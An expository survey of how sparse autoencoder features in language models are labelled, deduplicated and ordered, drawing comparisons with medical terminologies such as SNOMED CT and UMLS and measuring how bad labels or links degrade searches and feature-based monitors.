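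Detection scoring can't reveal this problem, because it tests each feature against random text, not against its neighbours. If "plural nouns" predicts where one feature activates, it may predict the other hundred equally well. McCann proposes a *discrimination score*. For each feature, the test finds the eight others with the most similar activations and collects pairs of texts, one activating only the feature and the other only the neighbour. The label passes if a language model can use it to tell which text activates the feature. With four pairs per neighbour, this takes 64 judgements, fewer than the 100 in Paulo and colleagues' cost estimate for detection. However, finding the neighbours requires comparing activations across the whole inventory, and McCann hasn't yet run the test on a large set of machine-written labels.

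The worst figures come from a manual check of labels on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features from many models. For *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) inspected 200 random features from one layer of Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of them, the passages that activated the feature most strongly had no sufficiently coherent pattern. Of the other 45, the label was accurate for 23 (11.5% of the full sample) and wrong for 22.

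The figure comes from one SAE and depends on judgements about which patterns are coherent, so it may not hold for other inventories. Good entries were also more common among the low-numbered features. The SAE's training method requires the first features in the list to rebuild the activity on their own before later ones add detail, which seems to make the early features cleaner. But even if the figure is several times higher for most inventories, someone searching by label would still find that a large share of the entries are useless or misleading.

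### Features that miss their own concept

A feature with a clear pattern and a label that describes it well may still fail to activate on many texts that contain the concept, and ordinary scoring will rarely detect this. Suppose a concept appears in one passage in 1,000 and its feature activates on half of those passages. Then about one in 2,000 of the passages where the feature is inactive contains the concept, and a random sample of 100 inactive passages has a 95% chance of including none of these misses.

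Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, found a way to test for them. They collected 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten more like them. The fraction of new passages that also activated the feature is its *sensitivity*. The prompt did not include the feature's label. In early trials, adding automatically generated labels had made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, apparently because the labels were sometimes too general.

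Researchers measured the sensitivity of features, meaning how often a feature activates on text similar to the examples that activate it. They sampled 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B. To keep the test fair, they dropped features that activated too rarely in 2 million tokens and features that often stopped activating when the passages were cut short, which left 2,061. Most of these were quite sensitive. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automatic test, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. A monitor that relied on one of those 82 features to detect harmful requests would miss at least half of the requests that resemble the feature's own examples.

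Tian and colleagues checked whether GPT-4.1-mini had simply written poor imitations. They showed people 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, mixed with genuine activating passages and unrelated ones, without revealing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones, which suggests that the failures were mostly due to the features.

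Average sensitivity also fell as the SAEs grew, from 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million. The decline remained after Tian and colleagues controlled for how often features activate. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one does. In Paulo and colleagues' tests on Gemma 2 9B, however, the median detection score for labels rose from 0.70 with 16,000 features per layer to 0.74 with 131,000. Enlarging an SAE to cover rare concepts may therefore produce features that are easier to label but less reliable as detectors. The sensitivity test excludes the rarest features, so nobody has measured theirs.

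Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found a similar conflict by comparing features with concepts that people had already marked. They studied image models, for which large annotated collections exist. One of the collections they used records details of birds, such as belly pattern, and the other lists the objects in everyday scenes. For each concept, they chose up to three features that together best matched the annotations. They took the best single match, set aside the images it accounted for, and looked for another feature to cover the rest.

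A match could still be accidental, for example if striped birds tend to appear against a certain background. So Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one thing at a time, such as turning a plain belly into a striped one, and checked whether the matched features switched on or off as they should. For one common type of SAE, the match with the bird annotations kept improving up to 2,048 features, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. In the everyday scenes, three of the four SAE types responded less correctly at the largest sizes. These results are weak evidence about SAEs with millions of features, because the pattern had exceptions and the largest SAE tested had only 4,096. But they do show that a feature can match a concept across thousands of examples and still fail to respond correctly when only that concept changes.

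A label can fail in many ways, so a single score is a poor basis for accepting it. *FADE* (2025) found that labelling methods built around one score often give incomplete or misleading descriptions. Its evaluation framework combines four measures, which cover the description itself, the feature's response to the described concept, and the feature's effect on the output.

### When the labeller marks its own work

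In Paulo and colleagues' main tests, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the labels and scored them, which risks hiding errors. For example, the model might label a feature for sarcastic praise as "praise" because it missed the sarcasm. When scoring the label, it may miss the sarcasm again, accept the sarcastic passages as praise, reject the unrelated ones, and give the label a high score. A scorer that recognised the sarcasm would reject the activating passages and give the label a low score.

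When Paulo and colleagues switched the scorer to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the median fuzzing score stayed at 0.76 and the median detection score fell from 0.74 to 0.72. The similar results are somewhat reassuring, but two scorers can produce the same median while scoring individual labels differently, and model families trained on similar text could make the same mistakes.

Human ratings are a better check. People judged how well 81 labels fitted 700 passages in total. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing and 0.59 for detection, where 1 would mean that the scores ranked the labels exactly as people did. The automatic scores can therefore separate good batches of labels from bad ones, but they are too rough to establish whether a particular safety-relevant label is right. For those labels, it is worth paying for both a scorer from another model family and a human reader.

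### Reading a label from the feature's direction

A newer approach does without example passages at labelling time. Meng and colleagues' SAEVerbalizer, released in August 2026, trains a language model to describe a feature when given only its direction. The model reads a fixed prompt that ends "The target concept is:". At one layer, the method adds the feature's direction *v* to the activity *h* of the prompt's last four tokens:

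$$h' = h + 0.2\,\bar{n}\,\frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The factor *n̄* is the average length of the activity at those tokens, so every feature changes the activity by the same relative amount. Meng and colleagues trained the later layers to turn the altered activity into a label, using up to 48,000 Neuronpedia labels that had passed a strict filter.

After training, the model can label a new feature in one short pass, without searching millions of tokens for examples. This could help most with rare features. On features it hadn't seen, the best version's labels agreed with Neuronpedia's 52% to 56% of the time, and 80.5% of the time for low-numbered features. Before training, agreement was below 3%.

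These numbers should be treated with some caution. The judge counted two labels as agreeing if one was broader than the other, or if they were closely associated. The test also used only features whose existing labels had passed the filter, and most of the labels in the manual check would probably have failed it. And since the method was trained on labels based on activating texts, it may repeat their mistakes. It did sometimes produce a more precise description. Neuronpedia labelled one feature "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while SAEVerbalizer labelled it "forever", the word on which the feature consistently activates most strongly. Auditors could start by checking labels on which the two methods disagree, although agreement is weak evidence that both are right.

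### Labels written by people

Neuronpedia began in 2023 with the hope that volunteers would do much of the labelling. It turned the task into an online game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) reports that players contributed more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, and that half of these scored higher than GPT-4's. Language models did the scoring. This suggests that the typical player was about as good as GPT-4, which fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that human and machine labels score alike.

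Volunteers could match the quality of machine-written explanations, but they produced far fewer. By March 2025, Neuronpedia held over 50 million explanations for more than 60 million features, and only about one in 5,000 of those explanations came from the game. Neuronpedia had closed the game in early 2024 because it served only one narrow research question and the site wanted to support more researchers.

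On 9 November 2026, Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced a new collection of 8.6 million neurons from nine models, along with 1.3 million community explanations. There are 130 times as many explanations as the game produced, so contributors probably generated most of them with language models. Even if each explanation describes a different neuron in the new collection, about 85% of those neurons have no community explanation.

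### Borrowing names from biology

Medicine and biology have names for many concepts, and a model trained on biological data may contain features that match them. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested this on Geneformer, a model that takes lists of genes as input instead of words and was trained on the gene activity of about 30 million cells. SAEs on all 18 layers produced 82,525 live features, and 43,241 of them (52.4%) matched at least one entry across five biological databases, including the Gene Ontology.

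To find a match, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes that activated a feature most strongly and checked whether a database entry contained more of them than expected by chance. Suppose an entry covers 200 of 20,000 genes. A random set of 20 genes would include 0.2 of them on average and would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of including five or more, so a feature with five would count as a match. Because this method involves a huge number of comparisons, Kendiukhov also applied a correction that should keep false matches to about one in twenty.

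Some matches are very clear. For example, one feature's top genes include CDK1 and CDC20, which drive cell division, and the feature matched entries for the cell cycle. Unlike a free-text label, a name taken from such an entry comes with an identifier, a definition and links to broader terms.

But a match doesn't name a feature the way a SNOMED CT code does. The 43,241 features had 336,067 matches, nearly eight each, and the test doesn't show which one is right. It also uses only each feature's 20 strongest genes, so it can miss whatever else activates the feature, as labels based on top examples can. An overlap with a known set of genes also doesn't show that the model uses the feature to represent the process the set is named after.

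Kendiukhov also tested the names by switching off 50 well-matched features one at a time. In the median case, the model's predictions changed 2.36 times as much for genes in the matched entries as for other genes, so many of the names at least partly describe what the features do. A second test used cells in which experimenters had suppressed a transcription factor, a protein that controls other genes. If the features represented this control, suppressing a factor should have changed the features linked to its known targets. This happened for only 3 of 48 factors. Kendiukhov concludes that the model has learned which genes tend to be active together, but very little about which genes control which. A feature that matches a factor's list of targets could easily mislead a user who takes the entry's name literally.

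The 47.6% of features without a match are harder to interpret. They may be noise, mixtures, or real biology that the databases don't yet cover. Nearly all of them tend to activate in groups that include matched features, but these groups are so large that almost any feature would belong to one. Under the same procedure, only 31.0% of the features in a second model, scGPT, had matches.

### How often trained coders agree

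Perfect agreement would be an unfair standard for feature labels, because trained people don't agree perfectly on how to code medical terms either. When three companies independently coded the same 319 clinical research concepts in SNOMED CT, no two companies chose equivalent codes more than 33% of the time. In about half of the comparisons, the codes were at least related, usually because one was more general than the other.

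Annotators agree more often on simpler material. Two annotators who separately coded short free-text diagnoses chose exactly the same code about three-quarters of the time. But reviewers judged 98% of the human codes and 88% of an automatic system's codes to be good or acceptable. Coders can evidently differ without either being wrong, since a diagnosis may fit several codes at different levels of detail.

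Feature labels have even more room to differ, because a labeller can write any phrase instead of choosing from a list. One labeller might call a feature "knee pain" and another might call it "joint problems", and both descriptions might be fair. If these were SNOMED CT codes, software could follow the is-a links and report that the first was a kind of the second. Feature labels have no such links, so a person or a language model has to read both and decide how they are related.

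## Deciding whether two entries are the same concept

A curator who finds "knee pain" and "joint problems" in one list has to decide whether to keep both. Ontologists follow the rule that entries and meanings should match one to one. An entry with two meanings is ambiguous, and a search for it returns things the user didn't want. Two entries with the same meaning are duplicates, and a search for one misses whatever people filed under the other.

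### How the UMLS merges names

The UMLS editors have to apply this rule to vocabularies that other organisations wrote. They group names that mean the same thing under one concept with its own identifier. The May 2026 release has about five names per concept.

Software first suggests which entries to merge. It converts each name to lowercase, removes punctuation, word endings and minor words, and sorts the remaining words alphabetically. "Osteoarthritis, knee" and "osteoarthritis of the knee" come out identical, so the software suggests merging them, and an editor can accept or reject the suggestion.

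Editors have to judge whether two names refer to the same thing, because spelling is only a rough guide and sources can define the same thing differently. "Gonarthrosis" and "Degenerative joint disease of knee" share no words, but both mean knee osteoarthritis. "Cold" can mean a low temperature, a common infection or, in capitals, chronic obstructive lung disease. MONDO and the NCI Thesaurus differ on whether knee osteoarthritis is inflammatory, but doctors using either definition would probably diagnose much the same patients.

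Curators sometimes get this wrong. Lee and colleagues counted tens of thousands of retired duplicates and ambiguous entries in SNOMED CT. A duplicate is in effect a missed synonym, and an ambiguous entry has much the same effect as a wrong merge. These errors built up over many years, and the counts include only those that somebody noticed.

### When one feature becomes eleven

Features have no agreed meanings to compare, so researchers usually start with their directions. The standard measure is *cosine similarity*:

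$$\cos(d, d') = \frac{d \cdot d'}{\lVert d \rVert\, \lVert d' \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always have a similarity close to 0. Many researchers count two features as a match if their similarity is 0.7 or above.

Features with similar directions tend to have related meanings. Near the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Templeton and colleagues found features for Alcatraz and the Presidio. Lake Tahoe and Yosemite were farther away, and tourist attractions in other countries were farther still. But relatedness fades gradually with distance, and no particular distance marks the boundary between two concepts.

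The number of entries for a concept also depends on the size of the SAE. The smallest SAE trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven, each covering something more specific. Researchers call this *feature splitting*. It does no harm if the pieces are easy to find and together cover the original concept. However, someone would have to rebuild a monitor that used the single San Francisco feature and decide which of the larger SAE's features to include.

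Larger SAEs also find concepts that smaller ones lack. The two larger SAEs for Claude had a group of earthquake features with no nearby counterpart in the smallest. To separate new concepts from finer versions of old ones, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the smaller SAE rebuilt the model's activity more accurately, the added feature contained new information. If it did worse, the feature overlapped with existing ones and the SAE was adding the same information twice.

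One comparison used SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. In the larger SAE, 657 features had no close match in the smaller one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure". Many of the larger SAE's features were therefore new, and much of the rest repeated or refined what the smaller SAE already had.

### Blue squares and Einstein

Sometimes a larger SAE combines concepts instead of dividing them. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six features, one for each colour and shape, and would need two of them to describe a blue square. An SAE with nine features could have one for each combination and would need only one. The sparsity penalty favours the nine combined features, even though they contain no new information and leave the list without an entry for "blue".

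To look for such combinations in GPT-2, the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's 49,152 features. This *meta-SAE* had 2,304 features and represented each original direction with about four of them. It represented the Albert Einstein feature with features for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. In a test, GPT-4o-mini had to pick the original feature from five options using explanations of its parts, and it was right 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of what distinguishes these features is still unexplained.

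Leask and colleagues call a set of units *canonical* if it is unique, complete and atomic (its units don't break down further). Their experiments suggest that small SAEs aren't complete and large ones aren't atomic, so no size would be both. They tested only two small models, with SAEs far smaller than Claude's, and they remain unsure whether canonical units exist.

An entry can be a valid concept even if it can be divided into simpler ones. SNOMED CT has a code for osteoarthritis of the knee, although users could express the same meaning by combining a disease with a joint. Its curators gave the combination a code because people need it, whereas an SAE learns a combination because doing so lowers its training loss.

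### A general feature with holes

Absorption is harder to spot than splitting because the general feature still seems to be intact. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested Gemma 2 2B on identifying the first letters of words. One SAE feature appeared to detect words starting with S, but it did not activate on "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", activated instead. The model could spell the word, and a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activity could identify the first letter.

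The researchers then switched off features one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature damaged the model's answer far more than switching off any other. But if they removed the part of its direction that indicated the letter S beforehand, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. The "short" feature had absorbed the information that the word starts with S.

The training loss explains why. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and that the model's activity for "short" contains one unit of each. With λ at 0.2, as in the earlier toy case, the SAE has two ways to rebuild it:

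| Features active on "short" | Total strength | Error | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" and "short" | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 | 0.40 |
| One feature that combines both | √2 ≈ 1.41 | 0 | 0.28 |

The combined feature rebuilds the activity just as well at a lower penalty. "Starts with S" stays in the list and still activates on "sand" and "silver", but not on "short". Chanin and colleagues proved that absorption lowers the loss whenever a specific concept always comes with a more general one. In their simulation with four artificial concepts, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one concept occurred only alongside another.

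They define the absorption rate as

$$\frac{\text{words on which another feature has absorbed the letter}}{\text{words whose letter the classifier reads correctly}}$$

Every SAE tested had some absorption, and the rate was higher in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active features per token. The measure is conservative because it counts a word only if the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly takes its place. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, also counts cases where the general feature activates more weakly or where several features together take its place.

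Peng, Kleinberg and Garg provide a clear numerical example from their work on atomic features. They took the feature that best detected words starting with "a" in SAEs of two sizes and measured how many such words it caught:

| Words starting with | 512 features | 2,048 features |
|---|---|---|
| "ah" | 100% | 100% |
| "ab" | 96% | 24% |
| "ap" | 88% | 34% |
| "as" | 99% | 39% |

The larger SAE had separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as", but none for "ah". The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it is probably worse than average. Still, a reader who saw only the feature's label and a few strong examples would have no reason to suspect that it missed three-quarters of the "ab" words. A feature for deception could similarly miss particular kinds of lies that had their own features.

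Training on more data doesn't reliably reduce absorption. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. The SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption than the one trained on the most.

### Two training runs, two lists

SAE training starts from random numbers, and a different start can lead to a different list of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same text in the same order, changing only the starting numbers. They then paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity, once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times,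 with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

For a small model, Pythia-160M, the two SAEs shared 42% of their roughly 32,000 features. For Llama 3 8B, the SAEs had 131,000 features and shared only 30%. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them appeared in none of the other eight.

Many of the unshared features were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its label scored 0.865 on the detection test. The feature paired with it in the other SAE responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Agreement also fell as the SAEs grew, which is a problem for anyone who needs a large inventory to cover rare concepts.

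A later study makes the disagreement look less serious. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 features each on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. This is well above Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the SAEs were smaller and partly because features only needed similar decoder directions to count as a match.

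The unstable features also mattered less, since removing some of them hurt the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Many responded to fragments of text. 39% of their labels mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable features. Although individual unstable features rarely recurred, as a group they covered nearly the same region of the model's activity in every run. Each run seems to have split that region into different features.

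More training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The type of SAE made a bigger difference. Most of these experiments used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features for each token. An SAE that used ReLU and a sparsity penalty had almost no unstable features, and 81% of its features were stable. However, it explained only 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for a TopK SAE with about as many active features. Claude 3 Sonnet's SAEs also used ReLU, so they may be more reproducible than Paulo and Belrose's results suggest. But Sonnet's SAEs are also hundreds of times larger, and nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the training to check.

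Good reconstruction does not show that a list is reproducible. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments on Gemma 2 2B, the reconstructions of an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions almost as well as those of the 500-million-token version, but only 2% of its features strictly matched. At 50 million tokens, 29% did.

A feature can have a good label without reflecting anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Labels for the SAEs' features could still get high detection scores, but very few of the features recurred between training runs. Checking whether a feature recurs can therefore reveal a problem that label scores miss, although it requires training several SAEs.

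### When two runs would have to agree

These experiments describe the SAEs that people have trained so far. Some mathematical results address whether better ones would converge on a single list.

Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, call an SAE *identifiable* if separate runs with unlimited data would find nearly the same directions and activate nearly the same features on each input, apart from their order and sign. They point out that SAEs with the same directions can still activate different features. For example, two SAEs might both have features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Given an activity of (1.6, 0.8), one encoder could use the first and third features with strength 1 each, while the other could use the first and second with strengths 1.6 and 0.8. Both rebuild the activity exactly with two features, but a monitor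 on (0, 1) would go off only with the second encoder.

Nelson and colleagues prove that two runs must nearly agree if three conditions hold. Both SAEs must reconstruct the activity almost perfectly. The features active on any two inputs, taken together, must have nearly perpendicular directions. The data must also contain a wide enough variety of feature combinations. The disagreement falls to zero as the reconstruction error does.

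They then changed the SAE to fit these conditions better. Features could have negative strengths, so that one could represent both a concept and its opposite. An extra training term pushed the directions of jointly active features apart, and in one version the encoder worked in several steps. To compare runs, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in either:

| SAE | Agreement, artificial data | Agreement, Pythia-160M |
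|---|---|---|
| Standard TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| With negative strengths | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| With separated directions as well | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| With a multi-step encoder as well | 0.997 | 0.38 |

On artificial data made from a known list of features, the full set of changes produced almost perfect agreement. On Pythia, where 40 features are active per token, the standard SAE's score means roughly 23 of them matched between runs, and the best version raised this to about 31. The multi-step version rebuilt Pythia's activity most accurately, but its runs agreed slightly less than the standard SAE's did. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation. Another possible explanation is that real models don't meet the conditions, since Claude's SAEs didn't rebuild its activity almost perfectly.

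Peng, Kleinberg and Garg make a stronger assumption, that the model builds its representations from a fixed set of atomic features. They also assume that each input uses only a few of these features, that the features' directions are distinct enough to tell apart, and that the features occur in varied combinations. Under these assumptions, the atomic list is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller list that describes the representations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for a single input.

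According to a second theorem, SAEs that are too small for the full list of atomic features still recover the most common ones, specifically those whose frequency is large compared with the combined frequency of everything that doesn't fit. Small and large SAEs should therefore have a core set of features in common. In tests on two embedding models, about 70% of the directions in an SAE with 4,096 features had a match in all five larger ones, up to 131,072 features. Between SAEs trained on different data, 26% to 59% of directions matched. For principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, the typical figure was 1%.

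The theory also treats splitting and absorption as temporary. One feature in the 4,096-feature SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the *Transformers* films, and the largest SAE had separate features for these. As the SAEs grew, they got worse at detecting words starting with "a", then recovered at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the researchers let the smaller SAEs use more features at a time, which suggests the limit on active features had been too strict. Chanin and colleagues were less hopeful, concluding that changing the size or sparsity probably won't solve absorption, but they tested only up to 65,000 features.

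These results are good evidence that SAEs recover some real structure. They are weaker evidence that a complete list of atomic concepts exists, because roughly 30% of the smaller SAE's directions didn't persist, and models could share a core of common concepts without the rest of the theory being true. Embedding models also produce one set of numbers per text, whereas a chatbot's activity changes with every token and may be less tidy.

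### Concepts that lie on a curve

Some concepts don't have a single direction, though everything above assumes that they do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examines how Llama 3.1 8B represents things that vary continuously or in a cycle. The days of the week lie in order around a loop, and temperatures and years form smooth, often curved shapes. When the researchers moved the model's activity along the path from Wednesday to Thursday, its output also changed smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does.

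An SAE could describe such a loop with a few features that are always active together and whose relative strengths give the position. But the SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained mostly covered each shape with many overlapping features, each active on part of it. Among the features for calendar years, some responded to the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The year 1987 might therefore activate one feature for years ending in 7 and another for the 1980s, with no entry for 1987 itself.

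This produces near-duplicates that no similarity threshold can sort out. For example, twelve features might be spaced evenly around a colour wheel, with directions 30 degrees apart. Neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.87, so a rule that merges features above 0.7 would merge red with orange and orange with yellow. Red and yellow would then share an entry despite having a similarity of only 0.5, and eventually every other colour would join them. A threshold of 0.9 would leave all twelve entries separate. Neither result is wrong, because the wheel has no natural number of entries.

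Two runs can also divide the same curve at different points, which would explain some of the disagreement between them. Bhalla and colleagues argue that both divisions can be equally valid.

They got better groupings by looking at which features activate together. They modelled the probability *p* of each pattern of active and inactive features as

$$\log p = \text{constant} + \sum_{i} u_i a_i + \sum_{\text{pairs } i,j} w_{ij}\, a_i a_j$$

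Here *a_i* is 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and *u_i* accounts for how often it is active overall. *w_ij* measures the direct link between features *i* and *j*. If it is strongly positive, they tend to activate together. If it is strongly negative, they tend not to, as might happen with features for Monday and Thursday. Either can indicate that they belong to the same shape. In a small test with three features each for colours, days and temperature, this method separated the groups clearly, while comparing the features' directions did not. It also found a group of features for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements, which nobody had been looking for. Bhalla and colleagues nevertheless call such grouping an unreliable workaround, because many features have mixed roles.

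If the groups proved valid, a curator could replace dozens of entries with one entry and a position. Medical records already store body temperature this way, as one concept with a number for the reading.

### Which list to curate

No one has yet shown that a language model has a single correct list of features. The theorems give conditions that would guarantee one, but real SAEs don't meet them all. The experiments support a core of fairly common features that recur across runs and sizes, but a larger inventory will add many entries that depend on how the SAE was trained.

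The core of features that recur across runs is worth curating and practical to find. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed close duplicates, and built a new SAE from those that recurred most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable features. Curators could also publish each feature's recurrence rate next to its label, so users know which entries to treat with caution.

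Some features that fail to recur across training runs are still worth keeping. In GPT-2, these unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and many of the concepts that matter for safety are rare. A feature that reliably detects instructions for making a nerve agent is useful to a monitor even if it appears in only one run in ten.

Whether to merge two entries depends on what the list is for. Someone monitoring for any mention of San Francisco can treat all eleven features as one and raise an alarm when any of them is active, but someone steering the model has to keep them separate because strengthening each one might have a different effect. An auditor has to report the merging rule and the SAE along with the number of features checked, because "we checked all 40 deception features" and "we checked all six" could describe the same work.

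## Ordering concepts from general to specific, and what a wrong link does

Even a list without duplicates doesn't show which entries belong together. A researcher who searches patient records for arthritis wants everyone with any kind of it, including people whose doctors recorded only "rheumatoid arthritis" or "osteoarthritis of the knee". Someone who searches a feature inventory for deception would similarly want features for forgery and feigned ignorance, whose labels may not contain the word. A user could find these by reading through a few hundred entries, but with millions, someone has to record in advance which entries are kinds of others.

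SNOMED CT orders concepts from general to specific using is-a links. A search for a concept returns every record that contains that concept or anything below it, so a doctor can enter one specific code without also entering the general ones. A wrong link can make the search miss relevant records or return irrelevant ones.

### How a classifier derives the links

Curators write some of the links, and the classifier derives the rest from the concepts' formal definitions. SNOMED CT's *stated* version contains what the curators wrote, and its *inferred* version includes what the classifier derived. Lee and colleagues used the inferred version for their counts.

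The definitions use a deliberately simple logic, because a computer can work through it efficiently, according to *Analysing Syntactic Regularities and Irregularities in SNOMED-CT*. A simplified definition of arthritis of the knee might be:

$$\text{Arthritis of knee} \equiv \text{Disease} \sqcap \exists\,\text{site}.\text{Knee joint} \sqcap \exists\,\text{morphology}.\text{Inflammation}$$

The symbol ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "has at least one". The symbol ≡ means that anything that meets all the conditions on the right is arthritis of the knee. Since November 2024, SNOMED CT has treated osteoarthritis as both degenerative and inflammatory, so its definition would be:

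$$\text{Osteoarthritis of knee} \equiv \text{Disease} \sqcap \exists\,\text{site}.\text{Knee joint} \sqcap \exists\,\text{morphology}.\text{Inflammation} \sqcap \exists\,\text{morphology}.\text{Degeneration}$$

The classifier checks each condition for arthritis of the knee. Osteoarthritis of the knee is a disease, its site is the knee joint, and it involves inflammation, so the classifier lists it as a kind of arthritis of the knee. The reverse link doesn't follow, because arthritis of the knee need not involve degeneration. Under the older definition, which mentioned degeneration but not inflammation, osteoarthritis didn't meet the last condition, so the classifier didn't link the two.

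A concept can also meet a condition indirectly. If its definition names a particular type of inflammation, the classifier follows that type's is-a links up to "inflammation". A change in one part of the ontology can therefore rearrange another. *What is the abdomen?* describes how curators who change the anatomy hierarchy can check the change by seeing whether it moves diseases and procedures to sensible places.

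The classifier can work out what belongs under a concept only if the concept has a complete definition, so curators must write links to primitive concepts, such as "drug action", by hand. Incomplete or inconsistent definitions also cause gaps. In *Analysing Syntactic Regularities*, the classifier placed "Dizziness present" under "Clinical finding present" but left out "On examination - joint effusion present", whose name suggests it also belongs there.

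### What one bad link costs

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how much bad links affect real searches. They drew on earlier studies for 407 is-a links that medical or terminology experts had judged missing and 48 that a physician had judged wrong. All were still uncorrected in the September 2023 US edition. They tested these links on the records of about 7 million Americans who had taken a Covid-19 test or had a diagnosis of Covid-19 or another acute respiratory illness. The records contained 567 million diagnoses, many in International Classification of Diseases billing codes, which the researchers converted to SNOMED CT.

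Suppose the link from a specific concept *c₁* to a more general concept *c₂* is missing. Let *N(c)* be the set of patients whose records contain *c* or anything below it. The *recall* of a search for *c₂* is the share of the right patients that it finds:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{|N(c_2)|}{|N(c_1) \cup N(c_2)|}$$

The vertical bars count patients, and ∪ combines two groups without counting anyone twice. In the 2023 edition, osteoarthritis of the knee had no link to arthritis of the knee. A search for arthritis of the knee found 47,552 patients and should have found 660,907:

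$$\text{recall} = \frac{47{,}552}{660{,}907} \approx 0.07$$

The search missed 93% of the patients. A researcher might not have noticed, because 47,552 people with knee arthritis is a plausible result. The gap follows from the older definition of osteoarthritis, so it was probably not a mistake.

A missing link can also affect searches for broader concepts, so Hao and colleagues averaged the recall over arthritis of the knee and all the concepts above it. The average was 87% when every concept counted equally and 97% when they pooled the patients first. Broad categories lose less because they contain many other patients, and because some of them reach osteoarthritis of the knee by another route, such as diseases of the knee joint. But someone studying arthritis of the knee needs the recall for that concept alone, which was 7%.

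A wrong link has the opposite effect, adding patients to search results where they don't belong. The 2023 edition treated any finding in the trachea or bronchi as a kind of tracheal finding. A search for tracheal findings returned 155,451 patients, but would have returned only 51,197 without the wrong link. The search's *precision*, the share of its results that belong, was 33%.

The damage varies enormously from one link to another:

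| Search for | Defect | Patients found | After repair | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of lesion | Lesion of joint missing | 2,165 | 1,605,587 | Recall 0.1% |
| Arthritis of spine | Spondylosis missing | 197,609 | 945,118 | Recall 21% |
| Inflammatory disorder of breast | Inflammatory breast cancer missing | 60,238 | 60,272 | Recall 99.9% |
| Cerebellar gait | Cerebellar ataxic gait missing | 33,246 | 33,249 | Recall 99.99% |
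| Disturbance in content of thought | Finding of thought content wrongly included | 212,681 | 8 | Precision 0.004% |
| Closed wound of head | Closed injury of head wrongly included | 201,061 | 193,926 | Precision 96% |
| Arterial anastomosis | Arteriovenous anastomosis wrongly included | 1,202 | 1,177 | Precision 98% |

Each row is a single bad link, and the ontology doesn't show which ones are serious. The damage depends on how many patients have the specific concept and whether the search would have found them anyway. The missing cerebellar gait link affects three people. Precision is undefined for 16 of the 48 wrong links because no patient had either concept.

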